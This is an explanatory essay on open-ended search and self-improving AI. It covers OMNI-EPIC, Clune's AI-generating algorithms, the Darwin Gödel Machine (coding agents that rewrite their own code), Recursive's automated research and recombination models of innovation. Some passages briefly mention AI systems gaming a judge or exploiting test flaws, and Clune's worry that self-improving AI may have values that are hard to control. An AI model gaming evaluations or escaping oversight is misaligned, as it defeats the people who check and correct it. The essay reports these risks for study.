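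Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, kept gaining new abilities for about a month before novelty began to level off, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended over that period. They expect POET to stop being open-ended once its agents can solve every possible terrain.

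If the results of automated research became too complicated for people to learn from, the research would stop being open-ended for people, even if another AI system could still follow it. Two observers could therefore disagree about whether the research had stalled without either being wrong.

The definition also leaves open which surprises are worth having. Hughes and colleagues represent interest by the observer's choice of what to predict. For example, a student might try to predict a paper's method and ignore its font. This is a sensible way to describe interest, but a program that has to choose its own problems still needs someone or something to choose what to predict.

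### Endless trivial variation

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) call this problem an Achilles heel of open-endedness research. A household robot could spend forever learning to arrange cutlery in slightly different patterns. Each pattern is new and learnable, so a filter for problems that are neither too easy nor too hard would let them all through. Every simple formula for novelty seems to reward some kind of trivial variation, as novelty search did when robots could leave the maze and drive off into empty space.

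OMNI uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. Language models are trained on a lot of human writing about what is worth doing, so they may be able to recognise interesting tasks without a formula that defines them. The program measures learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate on a task has changed recently, and the agent practises mostly on tasks where that change is large. The program then gives the language model the tasks the agent can already do, and the model labels other tasks as interesting or boring. The program multiplies the chance of practising a boring task by 0.001.

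Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three simulated worlds, running each method ten times per world. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time in the first two worlds, or at least 60% in the third.

| World | Possible tasks | OMNI | Learning progress alone | Random choice of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, a 2D game like Minecraft | 1,128 | 82 | 55 | 4 |
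| BabyAI, a grid of rooms and objects | 1,364 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| AI2-THOR, a realistic kitchen | Unlimited | 13 | 2 | 0 |

The last three columns give the median number of tasks learned. In Crafter, the researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 impossible ones. OMNI learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 for learning progress alone. It also learned more tasks overall, even though it mostly avoided the boring ones. A version that used the researchers' labels instead of the language model did hardly any better.

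These results show that a language model can recognise repetition, which is useful but much easier than judging which new idea will matter. The researchers decided in advance what was boring, and collecting five pieces of wood is an obvious case. In the kitchen experiment, the language model invented the tasks, while the other methods used random ones that were mostly too hard, so OMNI would probably have done better even if its tasks had been dull.

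### Programs that write their own worlds

OMNI could choose tasks only within worlds that people had built. Faldor, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed part of this limit by having a language model write the worlds as computer code. The program keeps an archive of tasks that its agents have learned or failed. For each new task, it goes through these steps:

1. It picks an archived task at random, finds similar ones, and asks a language model to propose something new, interesting and learnable.
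2. A language model writes the code for the world, the reward and a check for success. If the code fails to run, the model gets up to five attempts to fix it.
3. Another call to a language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different.
4. The program trains an agent, starting from one that has learned a similar task.
5. If the agent succeeds, the task joins the archive. If it fails, the language model changes the task and the agent tries again, up to a limit. Tasks that remain unsolved join the archive as failures.

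In one run, agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The program then proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross it by building on what it had learned on the moving bridge. When an agent failed on an obstacle course, the program made one with fewer obstacles. Both cases resemble POET, but POET changes numbers at random, while these changes came from a model that could interpret a description of the task.

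The longest demonstration covered 200 rounds and produced tasks such as kicking balls past moving obstacles, delivering objects and operating levers. To save computation, Faldor and colleagues trained no agents in it and assumed that agents would learn every task. They did train agents in five shorter runs. In the one they show in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected one as uninteresting. These counts are approximate, because in a study with 50 people, human judgements of success agreed with the automatic check only 72.7% of the time.

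To measure progress, the researchers added a third condition to ANNECS, requiring a language model to rate the new task as interesting compared with those already solved. This count rose for as long as they could afford to run the program, and it rose faster than in versions without the archive or the judge. But the program also uses a language model to select interesting tasks, so the version without a judge was likely to score lower on this measure.

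The evidence on variety is more independent. Faldor and colleagues converted each task's description and code into numbers, used those numbers to place the task on a grid, and counted the filled squares. The full program filled significantly more squares than either reduced version. That supports the claim that the archive and judge increase variety, though a wide spread on the grid doesn't guarantee that the differences between tasks matter.

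Language models have since written training worlds for several other systems. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, argue that earlier systems often found isolated skills instead of sustaining progress. Their program, DiCode, writes variations of a difficult survival game called Craftax to give an agent intermediate steps between what it can do and what the full game requires. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) uses a coding agent to build training environments, and *PlayTrain* (2026) trains agents on JavaScript games written by a language model. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) generates environments for navigation agents based on their mistakes. DiCode and the navigation work both invent environments mainly to improve a chosen ability, which makes progress easier to measure but brings back an objective. Clune has a more ambitious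 aim and treats generated environments as one part of a route to general AI.

### The limits of the judge's taste

If a language model judges what is interesting, the search may never get beyond what the model can recognise as interesting. A language model can distinguish many more kinds of difference than a hand-chosen MAP-Elites grid, but its judgements are based on what people have already written. It might reject an early stepping stone because nobody has yet described anything like it as interesting. In OMNI-EPIC, a language model both proposes the tasks and judges them, so a task it would reject may never be proposed at all.

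Zhang and colleagues expect any judge to develop faults once a system starts optimising for its approval. A task generator trained this way might, for example, learn to produce tasks that sound interesting but teach nothing. OMNI-EPIC doesn't train its generator this way, which reduces the risk, but its runs were too short to show whether the tasks would become repetitive later.

Faldor and colleagues reply that the archive keeps changing the model's input, so a growing collection of discoveries might lead it well beyond human examples. They call this a question for future research. They also searched online for their tasks and found no matches, but they can't rule out that the model's training data contained similar ones. Hughes and colleagues' definition gives some support to both sides. A model trained on fixed data can't keep surprising an observer who has fully learned that data, but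 new material in its prompt can change what it produces, if something outside the model checks the results.

OMNI-EPIC has such a check in its training step, because an agent either learns to cross the bridge or doesn't, regardless of the language model's prediction. But this tests only whether a task is learnable. To better judge whether a task is interesting, Zhang and colleagues suggest regularly retraining the judging model on new human ratings. That could correct its mistakes and widen the range of tasks it rates as interesting, but the program would still depend on people to decide which of its inventions are worth pursuing.

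## Could AI itself be produced by open-ended search?

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed using search to produce general AI, by which he means AI at least as smart as humans. He calls a program that could do this an AI-generating algorithm. It would start simple and find for itself the network designs, learning methods and training problems that researchers usually supply. POET was his group's first step towards finding training problems this way.

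### Two paths to general AI

Clune contrasts his proposal with what he calls the manual path, which he thinks most machine learning researchers follow without saying so. In its first phase, researchers look for the parts that intelligence might need, such as attention, memory and ways of exploring. Clune lists more than fifty of these parts and describes the list as very partial.

In the second phase, somebody has to assemble the parts. This is hard because the parts interact, so a memory module that works well with one set may fail with another. With 50 parts and two versions of each, there would be about a quadrillion possible machines. The most ambitious attempts Clune cites combined roughly six to thirteen parts. He adds that academic research rewards small teams for publishing a few papers a year, while assembly might take an effort like the Apollo programme.

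An AI-generating algorithm would leave most of this work to search. Clune divides the research into three "pillars":

1. **Learned architectures.** A program searches for network designs, including how many units there are and how they connect.
2. **Learned learning algorithms.** A program searches for the rules by which a network improves with experience.
3. **Generated environments.** A program invents the problems on which the networks train, and the order in which they meet them.

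Clune considers the third pillar the hardest, and his discussion of it relies on the idea of stepping stones. One option is to choose a target, such as a high score on an IQ test, and generate problems that raise a learner's score. He expects this to work only when the learner is already close to the target. He borrows Stanley and Lehman's example that nobody could breed bacteria into humans by selecting those that do best on IQ tests, since all bacteria score the same.

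He therefore prefers a program that keeps generating problems and solving them, and expects general intelligence to emerge eventually as the solution to some of them. He suggests keeping a new environment if agents trained in earlier ones still have something to learn there and learn it faster than untrained agents do. The second condition excludes arbitrary puzzles.

Neither condition favours general intelligence in particular. Clune acknowledges that an open-ended program could produce endless musical innovations without ever producing a general AI, so much depends on what kinds of problems it can invent.

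### Why Clune expected search to be faster

Much of Clune's case rests on the history of machine learning. Computer vision researchers spent years designing detectors for edges and textures by hand. From about 2012, networks that learned their own detectors did better and worked on a wider range of tasks. Clune expects learned methods to replace hand-made ones in machine learning itself. He also cites Richard Sutton's argument that simple methods tend to win in the long run if they can use ever more computing power. Small teams can also start on an AI-generating algorithm at once, without waiting for the parts of the manual path to be ready.

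His other main argument is that this approach has already worked once, because natural selection produced the human mind without aiming at it. This shows that the approach can work, but gives little indication of the resources it needs or how likely it is to succeed. Evolution had a whole planet and billions of years. We also could only ask the question if evolution had produced minds like ours, so we can't infer from this one case how often it would get that far.

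The objection Clune takes most seriously is that open-ended search would need too much computing power. Searching for a learning algorithm means training and comparing many learners, and searching for environments as well multiplies the computation again. He accepts that the manual path uses computing power more efficiently and might win for that reason. But he bets that researchers can work out which features of evolution mattered and skip the rest, which would reduce the computation by orders of magnitude.

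He was highly uncertain, but he thought his path was more likely to succeed first and expected the manual path to produce more useful systems in the near and middle term. He argued that even a 1% to 5% chance would justify much more research than the approach was getting.

### What language models changed

Language models are a serious challenge to this argument. People designed the transformer, chose next-word prediction as the objective, and trained the models on text that other people had written. The models became useful for a wide range of tasks without anyone assembling fifty separate parts or any program generating environments.

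Clune wrote that the manual path might need only a few parts, but that a system which learns everything from a few simple principles would look more like his own approach. This makes his prediction hard to refute, because the success of simple, scalable training could count as evidence for either approach.

Clune's claim has some support, though. One version of the second pillar trains a network until it can learn new tasks through changes in its internal activity, while its connection strengths stay fixed. GPT-3 does this when it picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Nobody designed that learning procedure by hand, so ordinary language model training produced part of what Clune wanted from the second pillar. But that training used one fixed objective, and he did not expect the most ambitious results to come that way.

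Clune's later work, including OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, uses language models as components of open-ended search. He had suggested in 2019 that an environment generator might learn from the internet, and a model trained on internet text does roughly that. Language models can also propose changes to code, whereas older evolutionary programs made random changes.

This greatly reduces the compute the search needs, because most random changes to a program break it. But the original idea was an algorithm that builds itself up from almost nothing, while these systems start with most of what people have written down. If one of them eventually produced general AI, much of the credit would belong to the manual path.

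### A learning rule found by machine

The three pillars have advanced unevenly. In 2019, Clune could already cite automatically discovered architectures that beat human designs on ImageNet. But humans invented the transformer, which has mattered far more since then.

The main examples of environment generation after POET are the programs that write their own worlds. Clune also describes an experiment in which one network learned to produce training images for another. The second network learned to read handwritten digits four times as fast from these images as from real ones, although people could not recognise anything in them. Because the generator had a fixed target, the experiment tested whether it could invent something useful, not whether it could keep inventing indefinitely.

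The clearest success is in the second pillar. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) had a machine search for a rule for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Under rules designed by people, the program usually predicts its future reward, then favours actions that turn out better than predicted. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, an earlier paper from the same line of work, explored whether a program could find an alternative to such basic ideas by learning both what to predict and how to learn from the predictions.

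The 2025 search trains two kinds of network at once:

1. Many agents play games. At each step, an agent's network outputs its choice of action and several predictions, including some to which the researchers assigned no meaning.
2. A second network serves as the learning rule. It takes in a stretch of play, including the rewards, and sets targets for the agent's outputs. The agent adjusts its connections to move closer to those targets.
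3. The program checks how much reward the agents collect after learning in this way. It then uses gradient descent to change the second network so that agents trained by it will collect more.

Oh and colleagues found that the unassigned predictions became useful during the search, carrying information about large rewards coming soon and about how uncertain the agent's later choices would be.

*Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the rule scored 13.86 on Atari games, higher than any earlier rule designed by people. The score is an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The rule also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three benchmarks that the search did not use. A second search in more varied environments found a stronger rule.

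This is good evidence that machines can design learning algorithms better than people can, at least for games. It doesn't show that the search has to be open-ended, because Oh and colleagues chose the games and the general form of the rule, and the search optimized a single objective, total reward. The benefit from more varied environments supports Clune's view that the pillars should help one another, because a program that kept generating good environments could keep improving the rule.

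Researchers are still working out the best way to run such searches. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note a severe lack of comparisons between the available methods. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) uses an AI agent to evolve optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's connections during training.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

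In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change would help. Nobody has built a practical one, because we can almost never prove in advance that a change to a complicated AI system will improve it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test and added an archive. Clune was one of the paper's senior authors.

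The machine evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and surrounding code that provides tools and instructions for approaching a task. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The language model never changes, so all improvement has to come from the surrounding code.

The program repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, which at first contains only the original agent.
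2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it goes on to further tests.
5. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

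On SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from Python software projects, an agent that passed the first stage faced 50 more tasks. If it solved over 40% of the 60 tasks so far and ranked in the archive's top two, it faced another 140.

The choice of parent depends on an agent's score and on how many working children it already has. Each agent's weight is

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

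where *α* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of its children that can edit code. The first factor rises steeply as the score approaches and passes 50%. The second halves the weight after one child and cuts it to a fifth after four. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Here is an archive with three agents:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
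|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 41% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 49% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.024 | 10% |

Agent B solves far fewer tasks than agent A but is more likely to be the next parent, because the program has not yet tried building on it. Zhang and colleagues adapted this method from Go-Explore, which also gives priority to places it has rarely visited.

Unlike the archives in novelty search and MAP-Elites, this one has no measure of how agents differ, and it keeps every working agent, including near-duplicates. Each run produces only 80 new agents, so storing them all takes almost no space, but a much longer search would probably need a way to tell which differences matter.

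### How much the archive helped

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the rate rose from 14% to 38% for the 50 tasks used during the search. The rise was smaller on the full Polyglot benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%, as one would expect when a search picks the agent that did best on a small sample.

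The search found sensible engineering changes. Agents gained tools for viewing particular lines and replacing short passages of text, whereas the original agent had to overwrite the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
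|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps the archive, but the original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps no archive and always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, almost all of the improvement disappeared. But this version is a weak baseline for judging the full system, because it builds on its latest agent even when that agent is worse than the one before, so a single bad change can hold back everything that follows. Its failure shows that a search needs to be able to return to an earlier agent, which any reasonable hill-climbing algorithm can do.

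The version that always builds on the best agent is a better test of the stepping-stone idea. It achieved about two-thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks, and the rest seems to have come from building on agents that were not the best. The line leading to the final SWE-bench agent includes two agents, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents and would have been discarded by a search that accepted only improvements.

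Some of this may be noise. Language models give different answers on different attempts, so a score of around 40% on 60 tasks can be off by several percentage points by chance. A supposed dip may therefore come from an equally good agent that had bad luck. A search that always follows the top score also risks using its whole budget on an agent that was just lucky, and an archive would protect against that even if no find were deceptive.

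At least on Polyglot, the difference between versions is probably not due to luck. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, well above the 30% for the version that always built on the best agent. However, each version got the same number of rounds, but not the same budget. A run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the runs without an archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each.

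Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvements still helped with other language models and benchmarks:

| Benchmark used in the search | Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
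| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that the improvements are general. The SWE-bench agent's results support this well, but the Polyglot agent gained barely more than a point with either Claude model. Its changes may mostly have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini, the model it used during the search.

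The search was only partly open-ended. People chose the benchmark, and the agents could not change it or the rule for choosing parents. Once an agent solved every task, there would be nothing left to improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, which would add the third pillar. They would also like agents to retrain the underlying language model, but left this out because of the cost. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and training a new language model for every child would cost far more.

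### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent which solves more programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which a group at KAUST in Saudi Arabia introduced later in 2025, drops this assumption. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it as rating an agent by how well all its descendants perform. An agent that scores poorly itself can therefore outrank a higher-scoring one if its descendants do better.

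This comes close to measuring directly how good a stepping stone an agent is. It resembles Kistemaker and Whiteson's proposal to compare candidates by their descendants' prospects. A new agent has no descendants yet, so the program has to estimate its prospects. It treats each family's success rate as uncertain, draws a plausible value at random for each, and expands the family with the highest draw. A family that has passed two tests out of three gets a much wider range of draws than one that has passed 200 out of 300, so small families are still sometimes chosen.

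The Huxley-Gödel Machine also comes with a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true productivity of every agent's family would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's original machine. Real programs can only estimate this productivity, so *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the measure as an approximation to that ideal.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that decides what to improve next, and no agent can change it. This is tolerable for programming tasks, because an agent that programs better should also be better at rewriting its own code. But getting better at other tasks, such as marking essays, does not necessarily make an agent better at modifying software. *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps the archive but combines solving tasks and making new agents in one program, all of which the agent can edit. Agents can then improve how they look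 for improvements, and the method can be used outside programming.

### Recursive and its first results

In 2026, Clune and several other researchers launched a company based on this thesis, Recursive Superintelligence. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* lists Tim Rocktäschel, who had led work on open-endedness at Google DeepMind, among the co-founders. Recursive repeats Clune's 2019 argument that automated methods replace hand-designed ones as computing power and data grow, and concludes that open-ended, self-improving AI is the fastest path to superintelligence. The company has also acted on Clune's expectation about computing power by signing a deal with AWS, which Amazon announced in July in *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*.

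Recursive published its first results on June 11. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose what to try next. The system follows many lines of research at once and combines promising ones. It also checks whether an apparent gain came from chance or from exploiting a flaw in the test.

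| Benchmark | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat autoresearch | Error of a small language model after five minutes of training, in bits per byte | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model to a set loss | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average efficiency of 235 graphics chip programs, where 1.0 is the estimated hardware limit | 0.699 | 0.754 |

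Lower numbers are better in the first two rows. The previous NanoChat record came from a public collaboration between dozens of people and hundreds of their agents. Recursive estimates that its solution trains to a given quality about 1.3 times faster. The speedrun gain is under 3%, on a task that people had been optimising for two years. In the third row, the system closed 18% of the remaining gap to the hardware limit.

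Recursive also started the NanoChat search from a plain transformer, without the improvements built into the usual starting point. The error fell from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the public project's record. The company points out that this may not be independent discovery, because the underlying language models may already encode many of the techniques. The best solutions combined many changes, including to the architecture, optimiser and compiler settings. One of the largest gains came from a better way for the model to use the last few words of its input.

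All three benchmarks have clear scores, and Recursive says it chose them partly for that reason. Experiments are quick, results vary little between runs, and cheating is relatively easy to detect. These are good conditions for following an objective. The results show that the system is very effective when someone supplies a reliable score, but they show little about how well it can choose its own problems. They also can't show how much of the success came from open-ended search and how much from stronger language models or more computing power.

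It is also unclear how much the discoveries will matter for larger systems. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which tested other agents on the speedrun, expresses no strong conviction that methods developed there would carry over to real model training.

These results are not yet recursive self-improvement by the company's own standard. In the interview *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, one of its founders says that using AI to make some other thing better is "just improvement". Making a small language model train faster falls into that category, unless the research system then uses what it has found to improve itself.

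Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Clune compares self-improving AI to image generation ten years ago, just before it became convincing, and thinks solutions to all the remaining obstacles exist and only need refining. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, told the magazine that it still depends on humans, partly because of how it gets its goals. Judging by the Darwin Gödel Machine and Recursive's benchmarks, Yang's description fits current systems better, since people set the goals in both.

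### Clune on the risks

Clune has warned about this research from the start. In 2019 he wrote that an AI-generating algorithm might succeed suddenly, before the researcher running it realised it was close. He also thought the resulting AI's values would be harder to control than those of a system people had built piece by piece, especially if it had evolved through ruthless competition. He added that simulated creatures might suffer during the process.

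In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune gives three reasons. He expects the benefits, such as cures for diseases, to outweigh the harm. He believes that people will build self-improving AI with or without him, so those who care about safety should take part. He also argues that open-ended search can make AI safer, for example by finding many different ways in which a model fails so that developers can fix them. The second reason is the weakest, because even if someone will eventually build the technology, another well-funded company could speed this up and leave less time for safety work.

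## Under what conditions do new combinations run out?

Much of the progress described so far came from combining existing parts. The transformer joined attention to residual connections, and Recursive's best training programs combined many separate changes. A fixed set of parts allows only a fixed number of combinations, so a search that only rearranges its original parts will eventually try every combination. A search can continue for longer, perhaps forever, if it can use its discoveries as new parts.

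### Counting pairs

A set of *n* parts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different pairs, so 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on long-run innovation, assumes for illustration that 1% of pairs are useful. Testing all 4,950 pairs then gives 49 new ideas, rounding down. If nobody can combine those 49 with anything else, the search is over. If they join the pool, each can pair with every other idea, and the search continues:

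| Round | Ideas in the pool | Pairs not yet tried | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | about 153 million | about 1.5 million |

The success rate is 1% in every row. The explosion comes entirely from the growing number of pairs to test.

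Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) builds a theory of economic growth on this feedback. Weitzman compares research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to breed new ones, which it can then cross again. He concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to process potential ideas into usable form, rather than our ability to generate them.

However, adding new ideas to the pool doesn't guarantee explosive growth. A starting pool of 100 ideas has 4,950 pairs. If only 0.1% of pairs work, these give four new ideas. Those four bring 406 new pairs, which on average contain less than half a useful idea, so the search will probably stop there. For this pool to keep growing, slightly more than 0.5% of pairs must work. A larger starting pool can keep growing at a lower success rate, because each new idea has more partners.

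The success rate could also change over time. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains that in Weitzman's model, growth can halt if ideas become progressively harder to combine, and can become infinite if they become easier to combine.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a related model to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their model, people combine or modify existing goods, and a very long period of slow change always ends in a sudden takeoff. *The TAP equation* (2022) analyzes versions of such models in which combinations can have any number of parts and old objects can disappear, and finds that growth can be much faster than exponential. Something must hold this process back in practice, since income per person has grown at a steady rate for the past century.

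Evidence on whether real inventors are running out of combinations is mixed. Clancy (2018), in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, finds that patents have made fewer novel connections between technologies since the 1950s. He warns that inventors can "fish out" a pool of ideas unless someone restocks it with new connections. But the economist Charles Jones cites another study of US patents, in which the share based on a novel combination rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades. The answer may depend on how finely one divides technology into parts.

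Medicinal chemistry has more natural units. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, split anti-allergy drugs into functional groups, the clusters of atoms that give a molecule its properties. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs were new combinations of known groups, and only 13% contained a group that no earlier drug had used. In Teng's economic model of the industry, growth continues even as new groups become rarer, but it falls to zero in the long run if firms can't recombine old ones.

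In Teng's data, a finished drug doesn't become a part for the next one, so the number of combinations is finite unless new groups appear. But 30 groups can make more than a billion different sets, so untried combinations can last for a very long time, though the good ones may run out much sooner.

### An urn that refills itself

The adjacent possible is the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for everything that can be reached in one step from what already exists. In *Kauffman's Law*, Kauffman (2004) defines it for chemistry as the new molecules that can be made from existing ones, and he also applies the idea to technology. Making one of these molecules brings others within reach, so the adjacent possible can grow as people or organisms explore it. Things more than one step away can't be made until the steps in between have been taken. Video sharing, for example, was not possible when internet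 connections carried 14.4 kilobits per second.

Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, turned this idea into a simple model. An urn contains balls of different colours, each of which stands for an idea, a song or anything else that somebody might come across. At each step:

1. Someone draws a ball at random and notes its colour.
2. The ball goes back with ρ extra copies, so familiar things become more likely to come up again.
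3. If the colour has never come up before, ν + 1 balls of entirely new colours also go in.

Suppose ρ = 4 and ν = 2, and the urn starts with one red, one blue and one green ball. If the first draw is red, the red ball goes back with four copies and one ball in each of three new colours. The urn now holds ten balls, five of them in colours not yet drawn, so the second draw has a 50% chance of being a new colour. If the second draw is red again, only four more red balls go in, and the chance for the third draw falls to 5 in 14, or 36%. If the second draw is blue, the urn gains four blue balls and three more new colours, and the chance is 7 in 17, or 41%.

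In general, after *t* draws that have produced *D* different colours from an urn that started with *N*₀ balls, the chance that the next colour is new is

(*N*₀ + ν*D*) / (*N*₀ + ρ*t* + (ν + 1)*D*)

The numerator is the number of colours not yet drawn. Drawing a new colour removes one from this number and adds ν + 1, for a net gain of ν. The denominator is the total number of balls, including copies.

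When ν is less than ρ, the copies eventually far outnumber everything else, and the chance of drawing a new colour is close to ν*D*/(ρ*t*). The number of colours then grows roughly as *t*^(ν/ρ). With ν = 2 and ρ = 4, this is the square root of *t*, so finding ten times as many colours takes about a hundred times as many draws. When ν is greater than ρ, new colours arrive fast enough to keep up with the copies, and the share of draws that are new approaches a constant, which is two in seven for ν = 6 and ρ = 4.

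Here are approximate numbers of draws for the urn that starts with three balls, ignoring the large variation between runs:

| Colours found | Draws needed with ν = 2 | Draws needed with ν = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93 | 23 |
| 100 | 8,400 | 290 |
| 1,000 | 834,000 | 3,200 |

The model allows for three long-run outcomes:

| Outcome | Condition | Number of different finds |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | New finds add no new colours | Stops at the number of colours in the original urn |
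| Slowing | ν is below ρ | Never stops growing, but each new find takes more draws |
| Steady discovery | ν is above ρ | Grows in proportion to the number of draws |

Discovery can slow much more than in the example. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) describes an older model, Hoppe's urn, in which new colours keep arriving but the arrival of one does not make others more likely. The number of colours grows only logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in draws adds about the same number of new ones.

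These outcomes describe finds per attempt, and finds per year can look different. If the number of draws doubles every year, the urn with ν = 2 produces 41% more colours each year, even though a shrinking share of draws is new. A growing computing budget could hide a similar slowdown in automated research for as long as the growth continued. Weitzman's explosion counts as steady discovery per attempt, because 1% of tests succeed throughout.

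Tria and colleagues compared the urn model with records of words in texts, tags on websites, edits to Wikipedia and songs that people played online. In all four, new items appeared less often as the record grew. Related new items, such as several songs by one artist, also clustered together more than in randomly shuffled versions of the records, which fits the idea that one novelty leads to another. But most of these novelties, such as existing songs that a listener played for the first time, were new only to that person. The model also leaves out how people combine ideas and whether the results are any good, so we can't use it to predict which outcome to expect in research.

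### Rewarding the simple steps

Whether a discovery is used in later ones depends partly on whether anyone keeps it. Two simulations tested what happens when a search stops rewarding simple results that complex ones could build on.

*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) describes a program that invented logic circuits, the building blocks of computer chips. The program started with one elementary circuit, NAND, and a list of needs, from simple logical operations to adding two 8-bit numbers. At each step it wired together up to 12 existing circuits at random. If the result met a need better than any earlier circuit, or did the same job with fewer parts, the program kept it as a component for later circuits.

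In runs of 250,000 steps, the program produced circuits that could add 4-bit numbers. With a shorter list of needs useful for addition, it produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. More than 10^177,554 different functions have the same numbers of inputs and outputs as that adder, so random wiring alone had essentially no chance of finding it.

Arthur and Polak then removed one need from the shorter list, the full adder, which adds two bits and a carried digit. In a million steps, the program did not produce even a 2-bit adder. They don't report how many times they repeated this test, but the result is striking because a circuit that got only some of the 2-bit adder's outputs right could still become a component.

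*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes a similar test with much clearer counts. Its "digital organisms" were small programs that copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for computing time. Performing any of nine logical functions earned an organism extra time. The hardest was EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and marks the positions where they match. The simplest function doubled an organism's computing time, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

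| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tested more genetic variants on average, 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million. With one distant target, an organism that was most of the way to EQU received no more reward for its functions than one that had made no progress. The reward therefore did not favor keeping the parts that EQU would need. In a deceptive maze, by contrast, the reward leads the search away from the goal.

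EQU could evolve without any one or two of the simpler functions because other routes were available, whereas Arthur and Polak's program depended on the full adder. A search with many alternative stepping stones is therefore much more robust than one with a single chain of them.

Some routes to EQU also included harmful mutations. In one population, a mutation that cut fitness by more than half came immediately before the mutation that produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In 3 of the 23 successful populations, the first organism to perform EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier, so a search that accepted only improvements would have missed those routes.

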